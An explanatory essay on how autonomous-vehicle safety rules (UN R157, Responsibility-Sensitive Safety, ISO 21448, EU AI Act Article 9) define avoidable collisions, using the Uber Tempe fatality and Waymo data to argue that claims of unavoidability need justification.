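UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. An active system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For some situations, the regulation defines this with a formula. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to impact at the moment of intrusion exceeds

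$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed, provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand. With a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The regulation also requires the system to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car, but only if nothing obstructs the view of her. A hidden pedestrian, the hardest case for a delivery car, falls outside this requirement.

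Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It turns common-sense rules, such as keeping a safe distance and taking care where visibility is limited, into formulas. A car that follows them should never cause a collision, although others may still hit it or make one impossible to avoid. For hidden pedestrians, a simple rule of this type is that the car must be able to stop within the distance $d$ at which somebody could appear. With a reaction time $\rho$ and braking $b$, the highest permitted speed is

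$$v = -b\rho + \sqrt{b^2\rho^2 + 2bd}.$$

With half a second to react and braking of 7 m/s², this gives the following speeds.

| Distance at which somebody may appear | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 20 mph |
| 5 m | 12 mph |
| 2 m | 6 mph |

The formula is exact, but someone has to decide what distance is reasonable to assume, and that decision determines how many people the car will hit. RSS makes the assumption explicit, so a regulator can challenge it.

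ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. For example, a camera can't see behind a van. The standard divides situations according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazards, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk meets criteria chosen in advance. The standard doesn't set one number for every vehicle, so a company could follow the process correctly and still choose a weak criterion.

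Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to take measures against those that remain. The residual risk must then be judged acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 9 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have separate approval rules, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them.

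### When "unavoidable" becomes an excuse

Critics of such standards worry that a company can call a collision unavoidable when its own design made it so. In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The local police chief soon said that the collision would have been hard to avoid whether a human or a computer was driving. The NTSB later found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, although a car at 40 mph can stop in about three seconds. The system never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The NTSB gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety management.

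Requiring zero harm would rule out driving altogether. Someone can step out 1 metre in front of a car, so even driving at 6 mph doesn't prevent every collision. Banning robotaxis wouldn't protect pedestrians if human drivers made the same trips. On Waymo's figures, a ban would have prevented 7 crashes with pedestrian injuries and led to about 93 others. Even if the crash rate assumed for human drivers were twice as high as it should be, the ban would have done more harm than good.

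That reply justifies accepting some risk, but not any particular collision. Whether a collision was unavoidable depends on what is treated as fixed. The Tempe collision was unavoidable only for software that couldn't recognise a person with a bicycle outside a crosswalk. A company that calls a collision unavoidable should therefore say which speeds, sensors and routes it considered, how many collisions it expected with each, and why it rejected the safer options. For the Santa Monica collision, Waymo has published a comparison with a human driver in the same situation, but an estimate of what its own car would have done at 15 mph would be more useful to the investigators.
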